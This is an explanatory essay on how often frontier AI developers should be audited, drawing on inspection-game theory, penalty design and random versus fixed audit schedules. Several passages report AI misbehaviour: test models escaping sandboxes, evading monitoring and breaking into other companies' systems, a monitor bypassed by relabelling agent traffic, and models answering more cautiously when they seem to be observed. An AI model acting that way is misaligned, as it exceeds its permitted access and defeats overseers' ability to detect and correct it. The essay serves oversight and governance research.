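# How Often Frontier AI Developers Should Be Audited When Capability Gains Are Hard to Predict

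## What an audit of an AI developer checks, and why its timing matters

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Under its definition, a company is a developer if it trains such a system from scratch or substantially extends what an existing one can do, but not if it only builds a product on someone else's model.

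In an audit of a frontier developer, an outside party with access to non-public information checks whether the developer's safety claims are true and whether it follows the rules set by law and by its own published safety policies. Game theorists and nuclear inspectors call this an inspection. The auditor needs non-public access because developers have real reasons to keep some of the evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The public therefore sees the auditor's conclusions but not the private evidence behind them.

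Audits take money, staff time and scarce expertise, so someone has to decide when to conduct them. This is difficult for AI because models change within months and the size of the next change is hard to predict.

### What auditors examine

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared AI with nine auditing regimes in other fields, including aircraft certification and the audit of company accounts. They sort AI audits into model, security and governance audits. A model audit tests what a model can do and how it behaves. A security audit checks whether anyone could steal the model or tamper with it. A governance audit checks who decides that a model is safe enough to use, what evidence they use, and whether they follow the written procedure. Brundage and colleagues add computing hardware to the list, since a company's records of its computing use can reveal a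 large training run that the auditors weren't told about.

Much of the recent concern is about new models that developers use in their own research and operations, often long before release. In July 2026, models under internal test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case and argues that evaluators need employee-like access to judge such risks reliably. Its best evidence is a pilot from March 2026, in which one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The software monitored only traffic labelled as coming from one tool, Claude Code, so changing a single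 setting to relabel an agent's traffic bypassed the monitoring entirely.

Testing the model alone would not have revealed that. Yet until recently, most outside evaluation consisted of running tests on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A test result also applies only to one model in one configuration. Brundage and colleagues describe how a sound finding about a well-controlled flagship product can mislead if the company runs a riskier system elsewhere, or if it later relaxes a filter or gives the same model a new tool.

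The alternative is to assess the whole company at intervals. METR tried this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. For risks from misaligned models, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this approach as much more promising than assessing a single model when it goes on sale.

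Continuous monitoring is the opposite extreme from the one-off test. It uses software to log changes and raise an alert when a deployed system departs from its approved configuration, and it can also involve people. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators permanently inside the developer, much like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They concede that this ties up staff on both sides and puts the evaluators' independence at risk. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Even with permanent evaluators, someone still has to choose what to check thoroughly and when, because a handful of people cannot re-examine every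 system every week.

Outside checks also vary widely in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed about two weeks later. METR had high access, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Four light reviews a year may well be worth less than one deep one, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits by the confidence they can support.

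### Deterrence and discovery

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on developers to check themselves. Developers have incentives to cut corners, and they do not fully understand the systems they build. An audit can help with either problem, but in different ways.

When developers have an incentive to break safety rules, the purpose of an audit is to deter them. A violation here means a breach of a safety rule or commitment that the developer could hide. For example, a safety team might be pressured to sign off early to keep a release on schedule. A developer that expects an audit must weigh the gain from a violation against the chance of exposure and its consequences before deciding whether to commit one. If deterrence worked perfectly, auditors would never find a violation, so a run of clean audits could mean either that deterrence is working or that auditors are missing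 violations.

One purpose of an audit is to find dangers that the developer may not have noticed. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Charnock and colleagues note that these incidents at first went undetected. The danger can also lie in a model's capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a disagreement about how capable models are can arise without the developer breaking any rule.

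Penalties do little to help developers discover dangers, because people can't be deterred from doing something they don't know they are doing. If a rule requires developers to search for dangers, penalties can deter careless searches, but they won't help find dangers that even a careful search would miss.

The two purposes also favor different schedules. Keeping the audit date secret may deter a manager who is thinking of breaking a rule, but secrecy by itself doesn't help auditors discover a misconfigured monitor. Discovery depends on how soon after a change somebody competent looks.

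### One audit a year

The rest of the argument uses a simple case. A developer has one full audit a year, on 31 December, and knows the date. On any day between audits, it may start a violation, have a capability jump, or both. A capability jump is a gain in a model's abilities well above the recent trend.

Such a jump need not look dramatic in the laboratory. According to Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025, were incremental improvements on earlier models, but they crossed "an invisible line" where coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. A developer may not recognise when this happens, particularly because capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,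 2026).

Whoever sets the audit policy for this developer has to choose a frequency, a degree of randomness and a penalty.

Frequent audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a light audit, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The distraction may be a bigger burden than the expense. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the interviews, document requests and tracking of repairs that take people away from safety and engineering work. Developers could economise by putting lighter interim audits between full ones, or by using an event trigger, a rule that an audit follows a specified event such as a large training run or the first internal use of a model. But these events can bunch together. In a single week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new or updated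 models, according to 凤凰网's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. If those releases had triggered audits, auditors would have been needed at all four companies at once.

Under a random schedule, audit dates are chosen by chance and not disclosed beforehand, so the developer can't prepare for a known date as it can under a fixed schedule. Charnock and colleagues see the appeal of surprise, since a developer that expects a visit can curate its documents, while one that might be visited at any time has a reason to maintain good practice. They also note that auditors need vetting, managed devices and supervised access, all of which take time to arrange. Surprise adds little when auditors are examining something the developer can't easily make look better than it is.

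The penalty is whatever follows a bad finding, such as a fine, an embarrassing publication or an order to stop using a model. The penalty can be close to nothing. In METR's 2026 pilot, each company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR said it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

To compare policies one needs a few quantities, and the example gives them a concrete meaning.

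Detection time runs from the start of a violation, or of an unnoticed danger, to its discovery. If auditors discover on 31 December that the developer has switched off a required safeguard, the detection time is 333 days if it did so on 1 February and 30 days if it did so on 1 December. For a danger like the one at OpenAI, detection time starts when the weakness in the controls appears, which may be long before any model exploits it.

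Detection probability is the chance that an audit finds a violation that exists. If the December auditors miss the February violation, it goes undetected for at least another year, and the detection time grows to almost 700 days. The probability depends on the kind of violation. Brundage and colleagues expect shallower audits to catch honest errors more readily than deliberate deception. The model's behavior can also make detection harder. Krywko reports experiments by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the person asking appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are a problem for anyone who relies on tests alone.

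Critical time is the longest detection time that still leaves room to prevent the harm. If it is 60 days, the audit on 31 December comes soon enough only for violations that begin in November or December, which is about one in six of the possible starting dates. For violations that begin earlier in the year, the audit comes too late to prevent the harm.

A false alarm occurs when an audit finds a violation where there is none. It costs the developer money and damages the auditor's credibility, and it is a real possibility in this field. METR wrote of its October assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An auditor who reports every suspicious interpretation raises both the detection probability and the number of false alarms.

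The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In the example, where the audit date is fixed, the hazard rate of an audit is zero for 364 days, and the audit is certain on the last day. If a lottery with a 1-in-365 chance of an audit every morning replaced the fixed date, the hazard rate would be the same all year, and the developer could not use the date of the last audit to predict the next. Capability jumps also have a hazard rate, but it can't be set, and nobody knows it with much confidence.

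### How much of a model's life falls between audits

The Illinois law SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the usual interval for company accounts, but developers release and replace AI models in less than a year.

*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (凤凰网, 2026) counts 14 flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI together released in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Opus 4.8 was therefore the newest model in its line for 57 days, and Opus 5 for 60. An auditor who came only on 31 December would arrive after both had been replaced.

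Older models stay in use, but perhaps not for long. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web company Vercel showing that a model's use halves about every six weeks. The data cover only one vendor's traffic, and its customers probably switch models more readily than most. If that rate held, a model launched on 1 January would have about a quarter of one per cent of its initial traffic left by a year-end audit. Most of the harm it could do through public use would have occurred before the audit, if it occurred at all.

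Release dates make an annual audit look more current than it is, because internal use begins before release and audit findings come out after the date they cover. METR's review of the models of 15 July appeared nearly four months later, on 5 November, and both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had come out in the meantime. In May, METR (2026) had published its review of a risk report from February. Developers' own reports also lag. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that a cut-off one month before publication would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seemed like "quite a while".

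Yearly audits are still useful. Brundage and colleagues think that annual or semiannual reviews suit the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its governance and safety culture. They would have training runs, releases and incidents trigger their own reviews, and use automated monitoring for the fastest-changing behaviour. Counting releases can also exaggerate the problem, since a new version does not always bring new dangers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes some people's disappointment with GPT-5 largely to more frequent releases, which had made each step look smaller. Many of those small steps would not change the conclusions of last December's audit, but release dates alone are not enough to identify the ones that would.

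## How audit probability and penalties trade off

Whether audits deter a developer depends on how likely an audit is, how likely it is to find a violation, and how much the developer then loses. A larger penalty can make up for fewer audits, at least up to a point, so how often audits have to happen depends on the size of the penalty.

Game theorists study this trade-off with a model called the inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work on it to the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned studies of inspections.

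### The inspection game

In the simplest version, the auditor decides whether to audit at the same time as the developer decides whether to comply. The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A violation is worth $100 million to the developer, perhaps because it gets a model to market sooner. An audit has a 50% chance of finding the violation, and if it does, the developer pays a $1.5 billion penalty. The auditor acts for the public, which loses $200 million from a violation. Finding the violation prevents $100 million of that loss, and an audit costs $5 million. The penalty goes to the treasury, so the auditor doesn't count it as a gain.

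Expected payoffs in millions of dollars are then:

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | auditor −5, developer 0 | auditor −155, developer −650 |
| Auditor stays away | auditor 0, developer 0 | auditor −200, developer +100 |

The developer's −650 is the gain of 100 minus half of the 1,500 penalty. The auditor's −155 is the loss of 200, minus half of the 100 that a discovery would save, plus 5 for the audit.

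A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by departing alone. This game has none in pure strategies, where each player always does the same thing. If the developer always complies, the auditor prefers not to audit and to save $5 million. If the auditor never audits, the developer prefers to violate. If the developer always violates, the auditor prefers to audit, and if the auditor always audits, the developer prefers to comply.

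In the only equilibrium, both players randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The developer is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain from violating. If the audit probability is p, then p × 0.5 × 1,500 = 100, so p is about 13%. The auditor is indifferent when the expected saving from an audit equals its cost. If the violation probability is q, then q × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so q is 10%.

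Real inspectors can come close to such numbers. Avenhaus models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the equilibrium chance of a check is the fare divided by the fine, and reports that the actual figures roughly fit. The model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognise the inspectors before being checked.

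### The compliance condition

The developer's side of the calculation gives a simple rule. Let G be the gain from a violation, p the audit probability, d the detection probability and F the penalty. A developer that cares only about expected money complies if

G < p × d × F.

In the example, F is 3% of a $50 billion turnover, the maximum rate in EU law, and the auditor needs an audit probability just above 13%. If the fine were instead $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, no audit frequency would be enough to deter the violation. Even if an audit were certain to happen and to find the violation, the developer would still gain $99 million after paying the fine.

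The result depends heavily on G, which outsiders can only guess. A company with a $50 billion turnover takes in about $137 million a day, so $100 million is less than a day's revenue. If a violation were worth $1 billion, one certain audit with a 50% chance of finding it would not deter the company, because the expected penalty under the $1.5 billion fine is only $750 million. A second audit in the year would raise the chance of discovery to 75% and the expected penalty to $1.125 billion, enough to deter the company. Four audits would raise the expected penalty to about $1.4 billion, but no number of audits could raise it above the fine.

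That calculation assumes that a violation stays in place and that each audit has an independent chance of finding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same assumption in an example where an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the deficiencies in those it checks. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. The book concludes that audit frequency matters less than the detection rate, because automated checks can raise detection at almost no extra cost.

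Algebraically, p and d count equally, so this conclusion depends on which is cheaper to raise. A better argument for raising d when auditing AI developers is that auditors who miss a violation because their tools can't detect it will probably miss it again next time. Repeated audits will then raise the chance of detection by less than the formula implies. For example, three audits that cover only traffic labelled as coming from one tool are hardly better than one.

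### The paradox of penalties

If the legislature doubles the fine in the example to $3 billion, the equilibrium violation rate stays at 10%, and the audit probability falls from 13% to 7%.

The larger fine doesn't change the violation rate because that rate has to keep the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing, and the auditor's costs and benefits haven't changed. If developers violated less than 10% of the time, an audit would no longer be worth its $5 million cost, so the auditor would stop and violations would rise again. The larger fine only reduces the number of audits needed to keep the developer indifferent between complying and violating. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) states that each player's equilibrium probability depends entirely on the other player's payoffs.

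Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran a laboratory experiment in Leipzig with 196 subjects to test whether people behave this way. Some subjects could steal money from one another, and others could pay to inspect them and earn a reward for each theft they uncovered. Each subject played 15 rounds with a low penalty and 15 with a high one. In theory, the high penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts also fell.

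Rauhut and Junker infer that punishment deters because people do not strategize as perfectly as the theory assumes. This is somewhat reassuring, but the thefts were worth small sums and the subjects had no advisers. A company with lawyers and a compliance department may behave more as the theory predicts.

Ishikawa and Fontanari reach a related conclusion by simulation. Their players copy more successful peers instead of calculating their best strategy, and the populations are small enough for chance to matter. Under these conditions, high penalties suppress crime, as do penalties barely above the gain from it, while intermediate penalties suppress it least. When inspectors are very rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering. If crime also starts out rare, inspectors find too little to justify their costs and give up, and crime takes over. Random copying describes frontier developers poorly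 because they plan ahead, though they are also a small population.

The paradox arises only if the auditor's reward doesn't grow with the penalty and the auditor decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile. In Avenhaus's ticket model, by contrast, the transport company keeps the fines. The equilibrium share of fare dodgers is then the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare dodging.

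### What changes when the auditor commits

An auditor can escape the paradox by announcing an audit policy in advance and sticking to it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Michael Maschler introduced it in the 1960s (von Stengel, 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

If the auditor in the illustrative game announces an audit probability of 14%, slightly above the threshold, a violation has an expected value of 100 − 0.14 × 750 = −5 million dollars, so the developer complies. The auditor's expected loss drops from $20 million, the cost of violations in the mixed equilibrium, to the $0.7 million it spends on audits. If the fine doubles, a 7% audit probability is enough to keep the developer compliant, so the larger penalty now reduces auditing without bringing back violations.

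Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a more general version for an agency that audits many claimants, such as welfare applicants. If the agency commits to its audit probabilities, higher penalties or cheaper audits never leave it worse off, even when the claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. The proof assumes that no claimant would want to cheat if certain of being audited. That assumption fails if, for example, the fine is $1 million and the gain from cheating is $100 million.

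One of their examples shows how sharp the threshold can be. Claimants can get 2 instead of 1 by lying, but liars pay a penalty of 4 if the agency audits them, so lying stops being worthwhile at an audit probability of 25%. Just above that, the agency's payoff is close to 1.9. At exactly 25%, claimants are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie and the payoff is 0.25. An auditor who doesn't know G precisely should therefore err toward auditing too often, since a few unnecessary audits reduce the payoff far less than an audit rate slightly too low.

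A commitment to an audit rate is hard to keep because, when the policy works, audits of compliant developers find nothing, and someone will propose cutting them to save money. Such cuts are harder to make if the law requires audits at a stated rate than if the regulator sets the rate at its discretion. The regulator must also avoid running out of audits, because in von Stengel's model, where the inspector has a limited number of visits, the inspectee complies only while some visits remain.

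In Che, Kim and Mierendorff's (2026) model, an auditor's wish to learn partly substitutes for a commitment to keep monitoring. An auditor that learns about risks only by monitoring has a reason to keep monitoring a developer that currently looks safe, because its information would otherwise become outdated. This incentive lowers the rate of violations in the model. The effect should be strongest where conditions change quickly, as they do in AI, provided the auditor uses the data.

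### False alarms

So far, a compliant developer has had nothing to fear from an audit. Now let an audit of a compliant developer produce a false alarm with probability α, and let the developer pay the same penalty as for a real violation. Compliance now has an expected cost of its own, and the condition becomes

G < p × (d − α) × F.

Deterrence comes from the difference between a guilty developer's chance of punishment and an innocent one's. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the required audit probability in the example rises from 13% to 17%. If an audit is as likely to accuse the innocent as the guilty, no penalty deters violations. A false alarm that the developer can quickly clear up weakens deterrence less, because the developer loses less than F.

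False alarms also weaken the auditor's incentive to inspect. Avenhaus considers an inspector for whom inspections are free. Without false alarms, that inspector can inspect every time, and the other side complies if the detection probability is high enough. With false alarms, inspecting a compliant party leaves the inspector worse off on average, so the inspector again has a reason not to inspect, and full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. The inspector can restore it by announcing, and committing to, how much evidence it will treat as an alarm, choosing the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters violations.

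*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin et al., 2026) applies the same game to training AI models, with one model solving problems and another auditing the answers. In equilibrium, bad answers become more frequent as the auditor loses more from each false alarm. Stronger penalties also weaken the auditor's incentive to audit. The paper's method changes the rewards as the models learn, which cut false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. A regulator can't revise its penalties that often, so the paper supports its diagnosis of the incentive problem better than it supports any particular policy for companies.

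More frequent audits also create more opportunities for error. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, combine the error rates of a series of checks. If each audit had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a compliant developer would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm over four audits and a 72% chance over twelve. If speed has no value, their analysis suggests that the auditor can wait for all the evidence and decide at the end. If delay is harmful, a good procedure takes a long time, on average, to accuse a compliant party and a short time to catch a violator.

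### What auditors are paid for

The basic game treats the detection probability as given, but a private auditor has to invest in tools and staff to achieve it. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) ask how a government should pay auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Companies that skip safety work develop faster and may win the market, but if an auditor catches them, they must slow down to half the speed of a safe company. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a low-quality one never does, but high-quality auditing costs the auditor one unit of profit. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to skip safety work, and all players gradually copy whoever does well.

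Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails almost completely. Companies behave well in front of a good auditor, which then has nobody to catch and loses its investment. Over time, auditors stop investing and companies become unsafe again. The other option is to pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back if the government later discovers unsafe conduct that the auditor missed. When companies adapt to the auditor, a good auditor ends up with 0.2 units and a bad one with zero, so auditors earn more by being good.

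The second scheme works better in the model but is demanding. The government must discover missed violations on its own, and auditors must accept a contract under which they can lose their income over a single failure. Bova and colleagues also find that strong auditing can slow companies down when the risks are too low to justify it. Their assumption that companies can observe audit quality is plausible for frontier developers, which work alongside their evaluators for weeks. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* reaches a compatible result. When an authority sees only how many offenders its agent detects, raising the expected punishment can reduce deterrence because the authority can no longer induce as much monitoring. If the aim is deterrence, it would therefore be a mistake to judge AI auditors by how many violations they report.

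### Violations that return in a new form

A penalty doesn't always end the conduct that led to it. A developer that has to stop using an unapproved model internally might use a slightly different model for the same purpose until the auditor notices.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that, once sanctioned, can pay to redesign its violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. When sanctions are limited, the firm does one of three things: it complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises the violation and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. More monitoring can end the redesigning, but only if investment exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring may produce more cases without reducing total harm.

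A simplified calculation, not taken from their paper, shows why. Suppose a violation earns a developer $1 million a day and each detection costs it $60 million in fines and redesign. The developer profits from resuming the violation if detection takes more than 60 days. If the regulator cuts detection time from 180 days to 90, it handles twice as many cases a year while the violation continues almost without a break. Cutting detection time to 50 days makes the violation unprofitable and ends it. A regulator that moved from annual to semiannual audits and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that frequency doesn't matter.

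Jin and colleagues add that the threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. Frontier developers are better placed than anyone to do this. If staff must review everything an automated monitor flags, the monitor's false alarms matter as much as the number of violations it detects.

The simulations in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) suggest a way to get more from the same number of audits. In them, firms learn to stay close to the edge of the rules, and the regulator has a fixed audit budget. Harm fell by about an eighth when the regulator added some randomness to the rules and intervened when measured harm was too high. The interventions contributed more to this reduction than the randomness did. Firms still spent 80% of their time on edge strategies, down from 87%. The benefit also depended on the harm being visible, which is a problem for AI risks that may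 cause no measurable harm until they cause a great deal.

### The limits of ever larger fines

If fines can replace audits, the cheapest policy in theory is an enormous fine with very few audits. In the illustrative game, a $150 billion fine would be enough to deter the developer with one audit every 750 years. Audits that rare would almost never find a danger the developer had overlooked, and the policy also has problems as a deterrent.

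Because of limited liability, a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Some frontier developers could be fairly small, since a company can qualify by substantially extending an existing system. If such a company were worth $150 million, a fine above that amount would not deter it any further. With one audit that has a 50% chance of finding a violation, the expected loss would be $75 million, which is too little to deter a violation that gains the company $100 million. With two such audits, the expected loss would be $112.5 million. Once the penalty has reached its limit, only more or better audits can increase deterrence.

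Suspending a developer's operations can cost it more than a fine. A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion would lose about $2 billion if a suspension halved its turnover for a month. In models of repeated dealings, the penalty is often to end the relationship. But the developer has to believe that the regulator would carry out the threat. Bova and colleagues consider a complete ban on an unsafe company implausible in most cases, and point out that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour.

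Large fines can also drive away honest participants. Suppose an annual audit has a 2% chance of wrongly leading to the full penalty. A compliant developer's expected loss is then $30 million a year with a $1.5 billion fine, and $300 million with a $15 billion fine. If the audit programme is voluntary, as METR's pilot was, the developer can leave. The regulator could keep the expected loss constant by auditing less often as the fine rises, but the developer would then face a small chance of a huge undeserved fine, which many boards would dislike even more.

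Developers may also respond to larger fines by hiding violations better. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) show this in a model of price-fixing cartels whose members can report to the authorities in return for leniency. When the temptation to report is what restrains the cartel, higher fines can lead it to work harder to avoid detection and to overcharge more. In the compliance condition, F rises but d falls, so their product may not change much.

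The effect on self-reporting depends on the penalty a developer pays when it reports. In the illustrative game, with a 14% chance of an audit, a developer that finds its own violation and stays silent faces an expected penalty of $105 million, so it will not report if it then owes the full $1.5 billion. It would report for a penalty below $105 million, but that penalty must also exceed $100 million, or the developer could profit by violating first and confessing later. If an audit is certain, the expected penalty for silence rises to $750 million, and the regulator can set the penalty for reporting anywhere between $100 million and $750 million. *Relational enforcement*, by Achim and Knoepfle, describes an arrangement of this kind, in which an agent that reports a breach pays fines until the breach ends, and inspections stop during that time.

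## How fixed and random audit dates affect the time to detection

The compliance condition does not depend on whether an audit finds a violation after ten days or ten months, but for safety, the delay can matter as much as the discovery. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) bring together game-theoretic work on when to inspect, much of it developed for nuclear facilities, and classify the models by the inspector's goal.

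In "playing for time" games, the inspector wants the shortest possible detection time and the violator wants the longest. These games suit cases where a developer has switched off a safeguard, since the risk builds up for as long as the safeguard stays off. In critical-time games, the inspector wins by detecting the violation within the critical time and loses otherwise. These suit violations that achieve their purpose at a definite point, such as a secret training run that takes a month. The concept of critical time comes from nuclear safeguards, where it means the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb.

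### One secret audit between two full ones

Suppose the developer in the running example still has its full audit every 31 December, and the auditor adds one interim audit during the year. For now, both audits find any violation that exists when they take place. The developer starts one violation on a day of its choosing and wants it to go undetected for as long as possible.

If the developer knows the date of the interim audit, the best date is the middle of the year. A violation that starts just after an audit on 2 July lasts about 183 days, until 31 December, and one that starts on 1 January lasts about as long, until July. Moving the audit in either direction lengthens one of the gaps between audits, and the developer will use the longer gap.

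The auditor can do better by keeping the date secret, but only if it chooses the date at random. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) explains why. If the auditor expected a violation on a given day, it would come immediately afterwards. A developer that expected this would wait until the audit was over, the auditor would then come later, and so on. In equilibrium, both sides have to randomise.

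Diamond solved this game for any number of audits in 1982. The problem came from reliability theory, where engineers ask when to inspect equipment that may have failed unnoticed. Diamond replaced the equipment with an opponent who picks the worst moment for the inspector. In the model, the developer can't tell whether the interim audit has already taken place.

The solution follows from the developer's choice of whether to wait one more day. Waiting costs it a day of violation. But if the audit happens to fall on that day, waiting pays off, because a violation that started just before the audit would end at once, while one that starts just after it lasts until the end of the period. If the period has length t0 and the time is now s, the developer gains t0 − s in that case. The auditor can make the developer indifferent by choosing the probability per day of an audit, q(s), so that

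q(s) × (t0 − s) = 1.

So q(s) is 1/(t0 − s). The probability of an audit is 1 in 365 on the first day of the year and rises to 1 in 134. By then the daily probabilities add up to one, which happens at the cut-off

t* = t0(1 − 1/e),

where e is about 2.718. In the example this is 231 days into the year, on 19 August. The auditor never comes between that date and the full audit on 31 December. The developer may know this, but it gains nothing from the knowledge, since a violation that starts on 19 August lasts 134 days, which is also the expected duration for every earlier starting date.

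To follow this schedule, the auditor can draw a random number U, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and audit at time t0(1 − e^(−U)). A draw of 0.1 puts the audit on 4 February, 0.5 on 24 May and 0.9 on 5 August. The auditor can publish the formula, because only the draw has to stay secret. If a facility might not grant access at the chosen time, such as 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday, Avenhaus and Krieger suggest using the nearest possible time.

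The worst-case expected detection time is t0/e, or 134 days, which is about seven weeks less than with a known date in July.

Secrecy alone doesn't produce this improvement. If the auditor picks any day of the year with equal probability, a developer that starts on 1 January expects to remain undetected for 183 days (a calculation not taken from the monograph), exactly as with the known date. Too many of the possible dates fall in the autumn, when the full audit is close anyway.

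### Two, three and more audits

The relative advantage of secret random dates grows with more interim audits. The table gives the worst-case expected detection time as a share of the period and, in brackets, in days for a one-year period.

| Interim audits | Evenly spaced, known dates | Diamond's secret random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 (183) | 0.368 (134) |
| 2 | 0.333 (122) | 0.214 (78) |
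| 3 | 0.250 (91) | 0.150 (55) |

For a large number k of interim audits, the random schedule's detection time approaches t0/(2k + 2/3), compared with t0/(k + 1) for known dates. With eleven interim audits, or twelve audits a year including the full one, random dates nearly halve the detection time, from 30 days to about 16. Three secret interim audits do slightly better than five announced ones, which would give a detection time of 61 days.

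A developer that knows the audit dates can start something an audit would detect right after one audit and use the whole gap until the next, while one that doesn't know the dates will, on average, start somewhere in the middle of a gap.

A single random draw sets all the audit dates in Diamond's schedule, and each audit has its own part of the calendar. With two interim audits, the first always falls before 2 June and the second between 2 June and 14 October. A draw of 0.5 puts them on 21 March and 25 August. This method prevents the audits from bunching together, but anyone who learns the first date can work out the second.

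All these figures assume that someone chooses the starting date that delays detection the longest. Accidental failures, such as a misconfigured monitor, aren't timed to avoid audits. If an unnoticed danger is equally likely to arise on any day of the year, a known mid-year audit finds it after 91 days on average, and Diamond's random audit after 110. (These averages are again calculated from the formulas, not taken from published results.) Even spacing finds such dangers sooner because it avoids long gaps. An auditor who adopts Diamond's schedule therefore detects accidents about 19 days later on average, but deliberate violations 48 days sooner.

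### When the developer can see the audits

In Diamond's model, the developer doesn't notice the interim audit unless it finds something. Avenhaus and Krieger associate such unobserved inspections with instruments and remote surveillance. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent might be an auditor who holds a copy of the company's logs and examines them without telling the company. Most audits are harder to hide because the developer has to arrange the auditors' access and so knows when they come and go.

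The result changes if the developer can wait until the interim audit is over before starting a violation. Suppose it tosses a coin on 1 January and starts the violation at once if the coin lands heads, or right after the interim audit if it lands tails. If the interim audit takes place at time t1 and the year ends with an audit at t0, the violation lasts t1 in the first case and t0 − t1 in the second. The expected detection time is therefore t0/2, or about 183 days, whatever t1 is. No schedule can do better against this strategy, and an announced audit in the middle of the year already does as well.

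Avenhaus and Krieger prove that evenly spaced fixed dates are optimal for any number of interim audits, provided that the developer can observe the audits and the audits miss nothing. The expected detection time is then t0/(k + 1), as in the middle column of the table. The auditor can publish the dates in advance. Random dates do no better, though they do equally well if they have the right averages and the audits stay in order. If audits are possible only on certain days, the auditor may have to choose at random between neighbouring dates to get the average right.

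Using Diamond's schedule against a developer that can see the audits would be a mistake. Its single interim audit comes early, after 134 days on average, because the schedule is designed for a developer that doesn't know when the audit has happened. A developer that does know can wait for the audit and then expect 231 days without another, 48 more than under the fixed schedule. With two interim audits, if the first came on 21 March, the developer could work out that the second was due on 25 August and start a violation that would last 157 days.

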